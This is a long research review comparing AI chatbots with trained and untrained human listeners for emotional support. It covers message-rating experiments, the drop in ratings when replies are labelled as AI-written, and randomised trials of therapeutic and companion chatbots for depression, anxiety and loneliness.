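When people judge a reply on its own, it has to seem complete, and language models tend to write that way. Gueorguieva and colleagues labelled what each part of a reply did and found that most AI replies followed the template earlier research had found, moving from paraphrase and validation to advice. In their first study, the template matched 83% to 90% of AI replies, depending on the model, and 40% of the freelancers' replies. In their second, it matched 60% to 83% of replies from newer models and 6% of popular Reddit comments.

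The models in the first study rarely asked questions (about 1% of replies for Qwen2.5 and 11% for Llama 3.1). If a trained listener answers a first message with "What have the evenings been like?", an outside rater has very little to judge, because the question helps only once the person has answered it. An experiment that rates single replies therefore leaves out much of what listeners learn to do.

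The experiments tested single replies, so they do not show how supportive either chatbots or human listeners would seem in a longer conversation. Chatbots would not necessarily lose their advantage there. Developers can instruct a model to ask questions, and GPT-4's replies scored higher than the crisis volunteers' on a measure of understanding that gave credit for asking about the person's experience. The studies also tested only models from 2025 or earlier.

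### What this means for trained listeners

Trained listeners, and even therapists, do not always write messages that readers prefer to a chatbot's. The quality of volunteers' wording is therefore a weak justification for a platform to use them. There is no obvious reason to expect a 7 Cups volunteer with an hour's training to write better single messages than a Toronto crisis volunteer, although 7 Cups listeners do at least practise in writing.

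These comparisons don't show that the volunteers' chats bring less relief, because none of them tracked the distress of people who had come to a platform for help. Apart from the Manchester studies, which measured feelings about everyday scenarios, they mostly asked readers to rate messages. Support that feels good can even leave people worse off, as in co-rumination, when people validate each other while dwelling on a problem.

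The benefit of practical suggestions did not depend on who made them, so once someone has said they want ideas, a human listener could offer one specific step instead of general reassurance.

A platform could also run a fairer test than any of these. With users' consent, it could have the listener on duty and a chatbot each draft the next reply at several points in a real chat. The user would then rate one of the two drafts, chosen at random, without knowing its source. Including 200 listeners would provide far more evidence about listeners in general than adding readers to a study of five listeners. The chatbot would need the whole conversation up to that point so that it, like the listener, could respond to what the user had already said.

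## What changes when people know a machine wrote the message

People rate the same supportive message lower when they believe a machine wrote it. In the most informative experiment, this drop roughly cancelled the advantage of the chatbot's wording, so people who knew the true source felt about as heard by a chatbot as by an untrained stranger. The third premise of the argument for parity, that chatbots' ratings hold up once people know the source, is harder to judge when the comparison is with trained listeners. Readers still preferred GPT-4's labelled replies to those of crisis volunteers, but these readers were onlookers rather than the people seeking support.

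### Koko's robot

An early comparison took place on Koko. *Towards an Artificially Empathic Conversational Agent for Mental Health Applications* (Morris, Kouddous and colleagues, 2018) describes a bot that reused replies peers had written to earlier posts. When someone posted a problem, the bot searched 72,785 old posts for those that shared its most distinctive words, then compared the candidates using a map of word meanings in which related words lie close together. If the best match was close enough, the bot sent a peer's reply to that old post and presented it as its own idea. The researchers set the threshold so that the bot would answer about one post in ten, and they excluded old replies that users had rated "bad".

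Some matches worked well. A 17-year-old who was too anxious to go to the grocery store alone received a reply meant for someone afraid to leave the house, and rated it "good". Others failed because of one detail. A young man worried about his confidence with a girl received praise for "a girl who is herself". Users rated 79.2% of the bot's 3,770 replies "ok" or "good", but they were significantly more likely to rate replies from their peers as "good". Poor matches probably explain part of the gap. Another part may be that users thought a robot was speaking, which would make a line such as "I've also struggled with an eating disorder" sound absurd.

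In January 2018, the researchers tested the effect of the source label alone. All 1,284 new users received replies that peers had just written. Koko introduced the first reply to two-thirds of them with "Someone replied to your post", and to the others with "I'm just a robot and I'm still learning, but here's a thought". Of the users who saw the peer label, 60.6% rated the reply "good", compared with 51.6% of those who saw the robot label. The 95% interval for this nine-point gap runs from about 3 to 15 points.

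The retrieval bot was far weaker than today's language models, but that cannot explain this result, because the bot neither wrote nor chose the replies. The robot's apologetic introduction might explain it. Morris and colleagues hoped the introduction would make users more forgiving, but acknowledge that it may have made them more critical. They also could not check whether users believed the label. Most people in 2018 had never had a good conversation with a machine, so the penalty could have shrunk since.

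### Separating the author from the label

More recent experiments vary the author and the label independently. Some people receive a chatbot's message and others a human's, and half of each group are told the truth about who wrote it while the other half are told the opposite. *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) used this design. Participants recorded a description of a complex situation in their own lives and later received a reply from either another participant or Bing Chat, a general chatbot. The human writers had no training but were instructed to make the person feel understood. The researchers matched the chatbot's replies to the typical length of the human ones.

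A Korean statistics course, *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, reran the analysis on the study's public data from 455 people. The first two columns of results below are in points on a seven-point scale. The last column shows the difference, in standard deviations, between a chatbot's reply labelled as AI and a human's reply labelled as human. A positive number favours the chatbot.

| Rating by the recipient | Effect of AI authorship | Effect of an AI label | Chatbot against human, true labels (95% interval) |
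|---|---|---|---|
| I felt heard | +0.57 | −0.68 | −0.08 (−0.34 to 0.20) |
| The reply captured what I said | +0.69 | −0.32 | 0.26 (0.00 to 0.51) |
| The responder understood me | +0.72 | −0.70 | 0.01 (−0.26 to 0.27) |
| I felt connected to the responder | +0.64 | −0.93 | −0.17 (−0.44 to 0.10) |

Labeling a reply as AI-written lowered the sense of connection most and ratings of accuracy least. The label reduced the feeling of being heard by about the same amount whether a human or an AI had written the reply. With true labels, the chatbot and the untrained humans scored similarly on feeling heard. But the interval includes the possibility that the chatbot is a third of a standard deviation worse, so the result doesn't establish non-inferiority with a margin of 0.2.

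The penalty was smaller when strangers were getting to know each other. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, had German students exchange answers to increasingly personal questions, such as what their most treasured memory was. Either other students or PaLM 2, a Google language model playing fictional students, had written the partner's answers in advance. Participants then showed how close they felt by choosing from nine pictures of overlapping circles. Closeness averaged 4.17 when the label said human and 3.72 when it said AI, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Among people who thought their partner was an AI, closeness still rose by about a point over the conversation.

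This study tested making friends more than emotional support, and the researchers excluded people with mental health problems. The AI label also made the partner's answers strange, because a treasured memory that is believable from another student is obviously invented when it comes from a machine. A chatbot that only listened and asked questions would not have that problem.

Labels had a much stronger effect on trainee therapists. *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study of 84 clinical psychology students by Samridhi Pareek and Gagan Jain. The students read three excerpts from real therapy sessions and three from a version of ChatGPT specialised with case studies and textbooks. When they did not know the source, they rated the chatbot's excerpts higher for empathy, professionalism and correctness. When the researchers swapped the labels, the students preferred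 the excerpts they believed came from a human. When they saw the true labels at the end, they rated the human therapists higher on all three measures.

Those students were training for the job the chatbot appeared to be doing, which gave them a reason to favour humans. They also judged material under both labels, and may have guessed from the contrast what the study was about. Six excerpts are too few to say much about therapists or chatbots in general.

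Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, gave each reader only one label, so that readers could not compare labels, and found little penalty for the AI label. In their first experiment, 641 people rated advice to a friend facing a breakup. An AI label lowered the average quality rating by 0.12 points out of five for human-written advice and 0.22 for GPT-4's, but the differences between labels did not meet the researchers' strict threshold for significance. Advice with no label scored almost the same as advice labelled human, which suggests that readers assume a human author unless told otherwise.

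Several features of this study probably kept the penalty small. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to sound human and chose the most human-sounding texts from a larger collection. They also excluded 288 of the original 931 participants for failing to recall their instructions, so many people may have paid little attention to the label. People may also care less about who wrote a message when it is meant for someone else.

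The next table compares chatbots with humans when everyone knew the true source. The averages for Kleinert and colleagues are partly calculated from their published group averages.

| Study | Chatbot | Human writers | Who judged | Result with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Bing Chat | Untrained strangers | Recipients | About equal on feeling heard |
| Kleinert and colleagues | PaLM 2 | Students | Conversation partners | About equal on closeness (3.7 against 3.9) |
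| Wenger and colleagues | GPT-4o | Untrained strangers | Recipients who had chosen the source | Chatbot slightly ahead on feeling heard |
| Festor and colleagues | GPT-4 | Untrained participants | Onlookers | Chatbot ahead on quality (3.91 against 3.64) |
| Pareek and Jain | Specialised ChatGPT | Therapists | Trainee therapists | Humans ahead |

None of these studies had a trained listener reply to a person in distress. If training makes a volunteer's messages better than a stranger's, the volunteer would have an advantage over the humans in most of these rows and also benefit from the human label. But the crisis volunteers in the previous comparisons wrote no better than selected laypeople, so platforms cannot assume that training provides this advantage.

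### Why the same words count for less

Morris and colleagues suggest that support from a machine may always seem inauthentic because a machine has not lived through anything. They also think the effort behind a reply may matter as much as its content, since it can be powerful to know that someone has thought about your situation and taken the time to answer. *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, from the Association for Psychological Science, makes a similar case that human empathy shows recipients they are worth the trouble because it takes time, attention and emotional energy, whereas a chatbot's reply takes it no effort.

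Wenger and colleagues tested the effort explanation and found it only partly right. In all four experiments, people thought more effort had gone into the AI's replies than into the humans', by 0.2 to 0.8 points out of five. If the penalty arose simply because people see chatbots as making no effort, the humans' replies should have scored higher. People may have been judging how much work a person would have needed to write the same thing.

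Effort seemed to count for more from a person. In the second experiment, each extra point of perceived effort went with one more point of perceived empathy for a human reply, but only 0.59 for an AI reply. The same people rated both effort and empathy, so a reply they liked may have scored well on both. Still, the pattern fits the idea that human effort carries a meaning that a machine's output lacks. It also means that a careless reply from a human listener may disappoint more than one from a chatbot.

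The label's effect also depends on the kind of reply. *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports nine studies, with 6,282 people, in which AI-written replies were labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. Replies labelled as human seemed more empathic and supportive, and the published version attributes most of this difference to replies that stressed sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. Such replies make a claim about the writer. "My heart aches for you" is false if a machine wrote it, while "You have had three losses in a year" can be true whoever wrote it. That would also explain why the label barely affected accuracy in the Bing Chat experiment but greatly reduced connection.

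Some of the penalty may be ordinary distrust of AI. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, an AI label made medical advice seem both less empathic (effect size 0.27) and less reliable (0.28), and reliability has little to do with shared feelings. If distrust is the cause, the penalty could shrink as people become more familiar with AI. USC (2024), where Yin and her co-authors worked, reports that the penalty was smaller among people with a positive view of AI.

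In the APS article, the psychologist Desmond Ong offers another explanation, which is that empathy builds relationships people can turn to in future. This probably matters less on peer-support platforms. Koko does not let two users keep in touch, and the penalty still appeared there. A listener on 7 Cups may also no longer be available the next day, though some users do return to the same one.

People may also write less when they believe they are talking to a machine. In the study by Kleinert and colleagues, those who thought their partner was an AI wrote an average of 182 words, against 198 for those who expected a human, and people who wrote less felt less close to their partner. The partner's answers were fixed in advance, so shorter messages could not make them worse. In a live chat, a chatbot given less detail could respond less well, and experiments with prepared replies would then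 understate the penalty.

A human label helps only if people believe it. Rubin and colleagues found that participants who suspected that AI had helped write a supposedly human reply thought it was less empathic. In the medical advice experiment, advice labelled as written by a human and an AI together scored no higher for empathy than advice labelled as written by AI alone.

People may often suspect that they are texting with a machine, even when the other party is human. In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, participants rated how strongly they agreed that they had chatted with a machine. Agreement averaged 5.92 among those who had used a chatbot, 5.12 among those who had typed to a human, and 3.10 among those who had met a human face to face. An anonymous volunteer who sends polished, generic sympathy could therefore be mistaken for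 a machine and lose part of the benefit of being human.

### Preferring a human anyway

In the experiments by Wenger and colleagues, the people who rated AI replies higher still tended to choose human ones. Across the four experiments, they chose a human between 57% and 62% of the time. When the problems were their own, they did so 58% of the time. Of those participants, 48% chose a human for most of their six situations, 26% chose the AI for most, and 26% split their choices evenly.

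This preference is mild and divided, and much weaker than the public's preference for human therapists over chatbots in the survey by Wang and colleagues. A therapist is a more attractive alternative to a chatbot than a stranger is, and choosing who will treat you is a bigger decision than choosing who will write you a paragraph. Participants also chose repeatedly, so curious ones could try both, which may have pulled the figures towards an even split.

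Better replies did not remove the preference. It was strongest, at 62%, in the experiment that used replies by crisis volunteers and selected laypeople, where the AI's lead in ratings was also smallest. Using AI more also does not seem to make people want empathy from it. Daryl Cameron, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *Q&A* (2026) that frequent users were no more willing to choose the AI.

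In these experiments, a human reply was guaranteed and took no longer than the AI's. On a platform with too few listeners, people would have to wait. Festor and colleagues report that participants in research by Rubin and colleagues were willing to wait significantly longer for a human reply even when an AI's was available immediately. But someone kept awake by a panic attack may not be willing to wait. In the Penn State interview, Joshua Wenger suggests that AI empathy may be most valuable when no human is available. A platform could show the expected wait for a listener and let each person decide whether to talk to a chatbot in the meantime.

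### Less fear of being judged

Some people are drawn to chatbots because no human is involved. *The Potential of Chatbots for Emotional Support and Promoting Mental Well-Being* found that users of the chatbot SimSimi disclosed depressed feelings and harsh thoughts about themselves at a higher rate than earlier studies had found on Twitter. The paper attributes this to chatbots seeming a safe place to talk without judgement. But Twitter posts are public, and friends and employers can often see them, so people might also be more open in a private chat with an anonymous volunteer than on Twitter.

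People also worry about being a burden. In interviews for *A Suite of Mobile Conversational Agents for Daily Stress Management (Popbots)*, five of 13 participants said a chatbot let them avoid imposing on others. One did not want to bother friends at work in the middle of the day. Three liked controlling how much they revealed, because a person is more likely to press for details. A volunteer listener is easier to approach than a busy friend, but still has feelings to consider and may ask an unwelcome question.

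Talking to a supposed machine can also be less stressful. *Perceptions of simulated artificial intelligence in medical consultations* found that people reported more stress with a human doctor than with what they believed was an AI. But the human doctors appeared in person or on video, while the supposed AI was a chatbot or an avatar, so some of the difference may come from being seen, which doesn't happen on 7 Cups.

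There is less evidence that people tell a machine more. In the main comparison of the medical chatbot experiment described above, disclosure did not differ significantly between the chatbot, the human typing and the human face to face. Kleinert and colleagues found that the share of words about the self, emotions and other people was almost identical whichever label participants saw. These averages could hide a minority who would benefit from the AI label because they would tell a chatbot something they would not tell any human. Neither experiment involved secrets that people were ashamed of, where fear of judgement should matter most.

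### Whether the penalty reaches distress

The label seems to affect people's feelings in the moment as well as their ratings. Rubin and colleagues found that replies labelled as human brought more positive emotions and fewer negative ones than the same kind of reply labelled as AI. People in the Bing Chat experiment also reported some unease when they learned that a sympathetic reply came from a machine, according to USC. Yet replies the chatbot had actually written were associated with more hope and less distress than those written by humans, so the wording again had the opposite effect to the label.

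The label seems to matter less when people have more time to unburden themselves. Hu (2026), in *Emotional Support through AI*, randomly assigned 279 people to vent to a chatbot that they either knew was an AI or thought was a human. Stress and loneliness fell, and the sense of social support rose, by similar amounts in both groups. Ovsyannikova and colleagues mention an earlier study in which a 25-minute conversation about feelings brought emotional benefits whether people believed their partner was a human or an AI.

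Yang and colleagues suggested that much of the benefit may come from putting a trouble into words, and these results are consistent with that. Rubin and colleagues measured reactions to a reply, which depend on what the reply means to the reader, whereas venting may bring relief before any reply arrives. Hu did not include a group that wrote without receiving replies, so the experiment cannot show how much the replies contributed, or whether stress would have fallen anyway.

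The experiment also did not isolate the effect of the label, because Hu slightly edited the "human" replies and presented them in a setting designed to make them credible. With about 140 people in each group, the difference in final scores would be uncertain by roughly 0.23 standard deviations either way. The experiment would probably have detected a penalty as large as the one for feeling heard (0.49), but it might have missed a smaller one. A smaller penalty could still matter, because the relief that briefly trained listeners bring is also small.

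*Attitudes towards AI counseling* also found a drop in stress despite lower ratings. Two groups of about 55 people talked to a counselling chatbot. Those who thought it was human rated its support at 7.12, and those who knew it was an AI rated it at 6.34. The second group's stress fell from 6.45 to 5.91, though without a comparison group that could partly be natural recovery.

When the researchers then told the first group the truth, the group's rating dropped to 6.61, which did not differ significantly from the rating given by people who had known all along. A platform that hid its chatbot behind a human name would therefore get higher ratings only until users found out, and they might then lose trust in its real listeners too.

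## Whether chatbots reduce distress, and whether a fixed method helps

Chatbots slightly reduce symptoms of depression over a few weeks, at least among people who start out with symptoms. The average effect size is about 0.3, usually measured against a minimal alternative such as a waiting list or a booklet. The evidence on anxiety is less consistent, and hardly any trials have followed people long enough to show whether relief lasts. Giving a chatbot a therapeutic method may add to the benefit, but of two trials that compared such a chatbot with ChatGPT, only one found a difference.

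### From Woebot to Therabot

The first influential trial, in 2017, tested Woebot, a scripted chatbot that teaches cognitive behavioural therapy. Seventy young Americans with symptoms of depression or anxiety either used it for two weeks or received an e-book about depression. Depression fell more in the Woebot group (effect size 0.44), while anxiety fell in both groups. Because the trial tested a short course in chat form, its results provide little evidence about language models.

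Therabot's developers fine-tuned a language model on therapy conversations written for the purpose. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025) recruited 210 US adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks, and the rest were put on a waiting list.

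Dartmouth reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression. After eight weeks, PHQ-9 scores had fallen by 7.9 points among these users and by 4.2 points among depressed people on the waiting list, so the chatbot accounts for just under half of the 51% reduction. The difference of 3.7 points is still large. It is more than twice the benefit of the volunteers' phone calls in Texas, although the Texas participants had milder symptoms to begin with.

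Staff also supervised Therabot. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice (Sohn, Ha and colleagues, 2026, *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots*). Someone who confides in ChatGPT has no such staff, so the result may not carry over to unsupervised use.

Chatbots may also help less when people are simply given access to one than when they have agreed to use one in a trial. Yesil (2026), in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*, reports that giving new and expectant mothers access to a generative chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression over a year. Shroff (2026), in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*, apparently describes the same study but calls the program a health chatbot, so it may have offered information more than emotional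 support. Many of the mothers may also have had few symptoms to relieve, and the level of symptoms at the start matters a great deal in the pooled results.

### Pooled effects

The largest recent meta-analysis, by Sohn and colleagues, includes 39 randomised trials published up to October 2025. Three others are narrower. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, the newest, covers only chatbots that use cognitive behavioural therapy. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* covers university students, and *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* covers only depression. In the table, positive effect sizes favour the chatbot.

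| Meta-analysis | Comparators | Depression (95% interval) | Anxiety (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sohn and colleagues | Any | 0.31 (0.17 to 0.46), 38 trials | 0.28 (0.05 to 0.51), 34 trials |
| *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* | Various control groups | 0.40 (0.17 to 0.62), 10 trials | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15), 8 trials |
| *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* | Nothing, or something undemanding | 0.41 (0.27 to 0.56), 3 comparisons | 0.44 (0.27 to 0.60), 4 comparisons |
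| *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* | Various control groups | 0.46 (−0.10 to 1.02), 11 trials | – |

The estimates for depression are fairly close together, but those for anxiety differ widely. The newest analysis rules out an average benefit for anxiety above 0.15, while the estimate in the student analysis is 0.44. The student figure comes from only four comparisons, all with weak control groups. Sohn and colleagues' figure comes from many more trials, but the results of those trials vary so much that the average is a poor guide to any one chatbot.

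Even for depression, the effect could differ widely in a new setting. The review of depression trials estimates a range from 1.50 in the chatbot's favour to 0.58 in the control group's. The review also reports a P value of .01 for its average effect but a 95% interval that includes zero. These results are inconsistent, and the interval is the safer guide. Much of the variation between the trials comes from the 2017 Woebot trial. Without it, the share of variation that reflects real differences between trials rather than chance falls from 87% to 60%.

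Results depended more on who was in the trial than on anything else Sohn and colleagues examined. The average effect on depression was 0.64 standard deviations in clinical groups, 0.34 in groups with milder symptoms and only 0.07 in groups not selected for symptoms. Some of the clinical groups had physical illnesses such as diabetes or arthritis and were not necessarily depressed. If the standard deviation on the PHQ-9 is 5 points, an effect of 0.07 is about a third of a point.

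Sohn and colleagues warn that high scores tend to fall even without treatment, but in a randomised trial this should affect both groups equally, so it cannot easily explain why the gap between them is wider. A simpler explanation is that people with few symptoms have less room to improve. The trials also differed in other ways, and those of sicker people may have used longer or more intensive programmes. People usually come to peer-support platforms because something is wrong, so the figure for milder symptoms probably fits them best.

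### Little of the evidence concerns language models

Most of these trials tested scripted chatbots. Only eight of the 39 trials in the analysis by Sohn and colleagues used chatbots that generate at least some of their replies. Two of the eight, published in 2021 and 2022, tested Elomia and XiaoNan, which are older than ChatGPT. Another, by Chen and colleagues, compared a chatbot with a nurse hotline. The eight ranged from a four-day trial for the general population to a trial of Therabot for people with diagnosable disorders.

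Analyzed separately, the generative chatbots had no statistically significant average effect, but their effect also did not differ significantly from that of scripted chatbots. Eight very different trials are not enough to show which kind works better. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a review of trials in adolescents and young adults, also leaves this uncertain. Chatbots that selected prepared replies had the strongest and most reliable effect on depression, while the estimated effect of generative ones was potentially large but too imprecise to be statistically significant.

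Yesil (2026), in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*, describes another review in which generative AI modestly reduced depressive symptoms, but poor trial quality made it hard to tell whether the technology was responsible. Trials of the older programs have similar problems. Sohn and colleagues judged 35 of their 39 trials to be at high risk of bias, mainly because participants knew whether they were using a chatbot and rated their own symptoms. People who have spent a month using a new app may want to report that it helped. The researchers also found signs that small trials with disappointing results for depression had gone unpublished.

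### Whether relief lasts

There is very little evidence on whether the relief lasts. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites an earlier meta-analysis of 18 trials in which benefits peaked at about eight weeks and had largely disappeared three months later. But *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* lists each trial's length, and only two included a three-month follow-up. Two trials of older chatbots can easily miss a small lasting benefit.

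Some newer evidence is more hopeful. Zijtregtop's *Can AI-Powered Mental Health Apps Improve Well-Being* describes a study in Mexico that suggests an AI-powered app can produce lasting improvements in well-being. But well-being is not the same as relief from distress, and an app may have many features other than a chatbot. Therabot's advantage was still present at eight weeks, but that is too soon to show whether people stay well.

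A chatbot can be useful without curing anyone, since people can return to it whenever they feel bad. Its value then depends on whether it keeps helping with repeated use. Few trials can test this, because most stop after several weeks, while the program is still fairly new to its users.

### A therapeutic method compared with ChatGPT

When a trial compares two chatbots, both groups have something new to try, so novelty and hope should affect them more equally than when one group is on a waiting list.

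*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, 2026) reports a small Czech trial of ChatMind, an app that uses a language model to deliver solution-focused therapy. Each session first establishes the problem and what the user hopes for, then works towards a solution or a small step that would improve things. The trial compared ChatMind with ChatGPT, running mostly on GPT-4o, and with a group that only filled in questionnaires.

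In an invented example, a man dreads going to work because his manager criticises him in front of others. ChatGPT might sympathise, ask what happened and suggest several ways to raise it with the manager. A solution-focused chatbot might ask him to describe a recent day that was slightly less bad, learn that he ate lunch with a colleague that day, and agree with him that he will do so again on Thursday. He may feel equally understood in both conversations, but the second is intended to leave him with one specific thing to do.

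The 147 participants were native English speakers, mainly from North America, who were not receiving psychiatric treatment. The researchers asked both chatbot groups to complete nine sessions over three weeks, and told the ChatGPT group to talk for at least ten minutes each time about whatever was bothering them, as if to a therapy chatbot. On the PHQ-9, ChatMind users improved 2.7 points more than the questionnaire group (95% interval 0.6 to 4.7), and ChatGPT users 2.5 points more (0.3 to 4.6). Neither chatbot had a significant effect on anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression that also covers its effect on daily life.

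The two chatbots differed by 0.2 PHQ-9 points, with an interval from 2.6 points in ChatMind's favour to 2.2 in ChatGPT's. The trial therefore could not rule out a two-point benefit from the method, and a benefit of that size would be well worth having. It was a feasibility trial, and its sample-size calculation assumed a very large effect of 1.24 standard deviations.

Dropout makes the result even less certain. According to the paper's text, 92 of the 147 people completed the final survey, but one of its tables implies only 71. People who began with a favourable view of AI were more likely to stay. All participants knew which group they were in, and those made to wait for ChatMind may have been disappointed. Their PHQ-9 scores rose by an estimated 0.6 points, which added to both chatbots' apparent benefit.

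ChatGPT seemed easier to stick with. Kuta reports that 62% of its users completed all nine sessions, compared with 39% of ChatMind users. ChatMind required a promo code and had a more rigid format, which may have put people off. But the 62% could be too high, because ChatGPT users only had to confirm each week that they had done the task, while the researchers tracked ChatMind sessions through the app.

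In the larger trial, *Exploring the Effectiveness of a Psychological Counseling Domain-Specific Chatbot (Nancy)*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested Nancy, a therapeutic chatbot that runs on a language model built for psychological counselling. The researchers randomly assigned 501 Mandarin-speaking adults with at least mild depression or anxiety to Nancy, ChatGPT, an educational e-book or a waiting list. After 28 days, Nancy users had the lowest scores on both main measures.

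| Compared with | Nancy's advantage on the PHQ-9 (95% interval) | Nancy's advantage on the GAD-7 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2.1 (0.6 to 3.7) | 1.6 (0.1 to 3.1) |
| Waiting list | 3.0 (1.5 to 4.4) | 1.9 (0.6 to 3.2) |
| E-book | 5.8 (4.4 to 7.2) | 3.4 (2.0 to 4.7) |

Subtracting one row from another shows that ChatGPT users ended up only about 0.8 PHQ-9 points better off than people on the waiting list, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with the e-book ended up about 2.9 points worse off than the waiting list, and a booklet is unlikely to make people that much more depressed. The e-book group may have resented getting a booklet when others got a chatbot, or the statistical method that filled in missing scores may have distorted the result. The very large effect relative to the e-book (1.10) is therefore best ignored, and the problem with that group is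 a reason for some caution about the other comparisons.

Users rated Nancy and ChatGPT almost identically for empathy, at 35.5 and 34.9. If Nancy did reduce symptoms more than ChatGPT, something besides feeling heard produced the difference, such as better questions or exercises that people went on to use. Nancy's users also exchanged slightly more messages on the days they used it (a median of 17.2, compared with 16.4 for ChatGPT), but such a small difference can hardly explain a two-point gap in symptoms.

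In Nancy's results, ratings of positive and negative emotion did not differ significantly between any of the four groups, even though depression scores did. The PHQ-9, which measured depression, also covers sleep, appetite, energy and concentration, so Nancy may have helped with these more than with mood. Mood may matter more to someone who comes to a listener because they feel awful that night.

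The two trials' results differ but are compatible, because the Czech estimate is so imprecise. Weighting each trial by its precision gives the therapeutic chatbots an average advantage over ChatGPT of about 1.6 PHQ-9 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 2.9. This average is only a rough guide, because Nancy accounts for about 70% of the weight and the two programs use different methods. Other evidence points the same way but concerns the quality of therapy rather than relief from distress. Intelligibberish's *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial* (2026) describes an experiment in which adding a "cognitive layer" to a language model improved its delivery of cognitive behavioural therapy. The experiment also included human therapists.

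ChatGPT did better against an inactive group in the Czech trial than in the trial of Nancy, perhaps because participants in the Czech trial were instructed to bring their troubles to the chatbot three times a week, which gave the conversations some structure. Most people who use ChatGPT for support have no such schedule.

### Companions and everyday conversation

Trials of more ordinary conversation have found no overall benefit, although they measured loneliness and social life instead of depression. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. Each person was randomly assigned to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, time spent with other people,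 emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use of it.

The experiment had about 327 people in each of its three conversation groups, enough to estimate differences between the groups to within roughly 0.15 standard deviations. Talking to a chatbot about personal matters every day therefore probably did not make people much less lonely than talking to it about impersonal ones. But everyone used a chatbot, so the experiment cannot show whether any of these conversations were better than not using one.

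People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes on all four measures, whichever condition they were in. This does not show that heavy use harmed them, because the researchers assigned the type of conversation but set only a minimum for how long people talked each day, and lonely people may have talked for longer. OpenAI, whose staff worked on the study, also describes these links as correlations. In its summary, OpenAI says that impersonal conversations tended to increase emotional dependence, especially among heavy users, but the revised paper reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

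*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) did include a group without a chatbot. For at least ten minutes a day over 21 days, 183 people either chatted with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or played word games. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, relationships with family and friends, or social health (a measure of belonging and satisfaction with relationships). If the groups were about equal in size, the study could have missed an effect smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations, which is roughly the average benefit of chatbots for depression.

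People who most wanted company tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and people who saw it that way reported that it had more impact on their social lives. The measure of impact counted both helpful and harmful changes, so a high score does not mean that Replika helped them. The researchers also did not assign people to see Replika as humanlike, and people who expected a lot from it may have noticed more changes.

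Li and colleagues judge the evidence to be stronger for therapeutic chatbots, particularly for short-term relief of symptoms, than for companions, where evidence of lasting relief from loneliness is still emerging. This doesn't establish that therapy-like programmes work and open conversation doesn't, because the two sets of trials differ in much more than method. Therapeutic chatbots are often tested on people with symptoms, whereas neither Fang and colleagues nor Guingrich and Graziano set out to recruit people in distress. Loneliness may also be harder to change than low mood, because relieving it may require other people to respond.

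A fixed method might still help, because a programme can teach a skill that the person can use after the conversation ends, such as checking whether a bleak thought is true, and can ask next time whether they used it. Open conversation may drift towards whatever the user already thinks about. That could comfort someone who needs to talk about a problem, but it could also let them go over the same grievance every night.

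Yet trained listeners also offer mostly open conversation, and the volunteers in Texas reduced depression and anxiety without using any therapeutic technique. The lack of a method therefore cannot by itself explain why a chatbot would fail to help. Unlike Replika, the Texas volunteers were human, telephoned people who were often alone, and passed practical concerns to the charity's staff.

### When the control group also has something to do

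Any benefit of a chatbot should shrink when the comparison group also has a daily task. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* had no comparison group at all. Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues gave 125 US adults their company's supportive chatbot for two weeks. Depression and anxiety both fell by 0.32 standard deviations among those who started with at least mild symptoms. The chatbot may not have caused this improvement, because Cuijpers and colleagues found that people on waiting lists for depression therapy typically improve by 0.37 standard deviations.

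Participants could earn up to $275, which probably explains why 95% of them finished, a far higher rate than in the unpaid Czech trial. We don't know how many would have kept using the chatbot without payment.

Comparing chatbot users with people on a waiting list accounts for natural recovery but not for the routine of using a chatbot. People who open an app every evening set aside time for themselves, put their day into words and expect to feel better. Keeping a diary can provide the same routine without the replies. Suppose that chatbot users improve by four PHQ-9 points, of which two come from natural recovery, one from the routine and one from what the chatbot writes. With a standard deviation of 5, the effect size is 0.4 against a waiting list but 0.2 against a diary. A trial that uses the diary comparison then needs about 392 people per group for 80% power, instead of 98.

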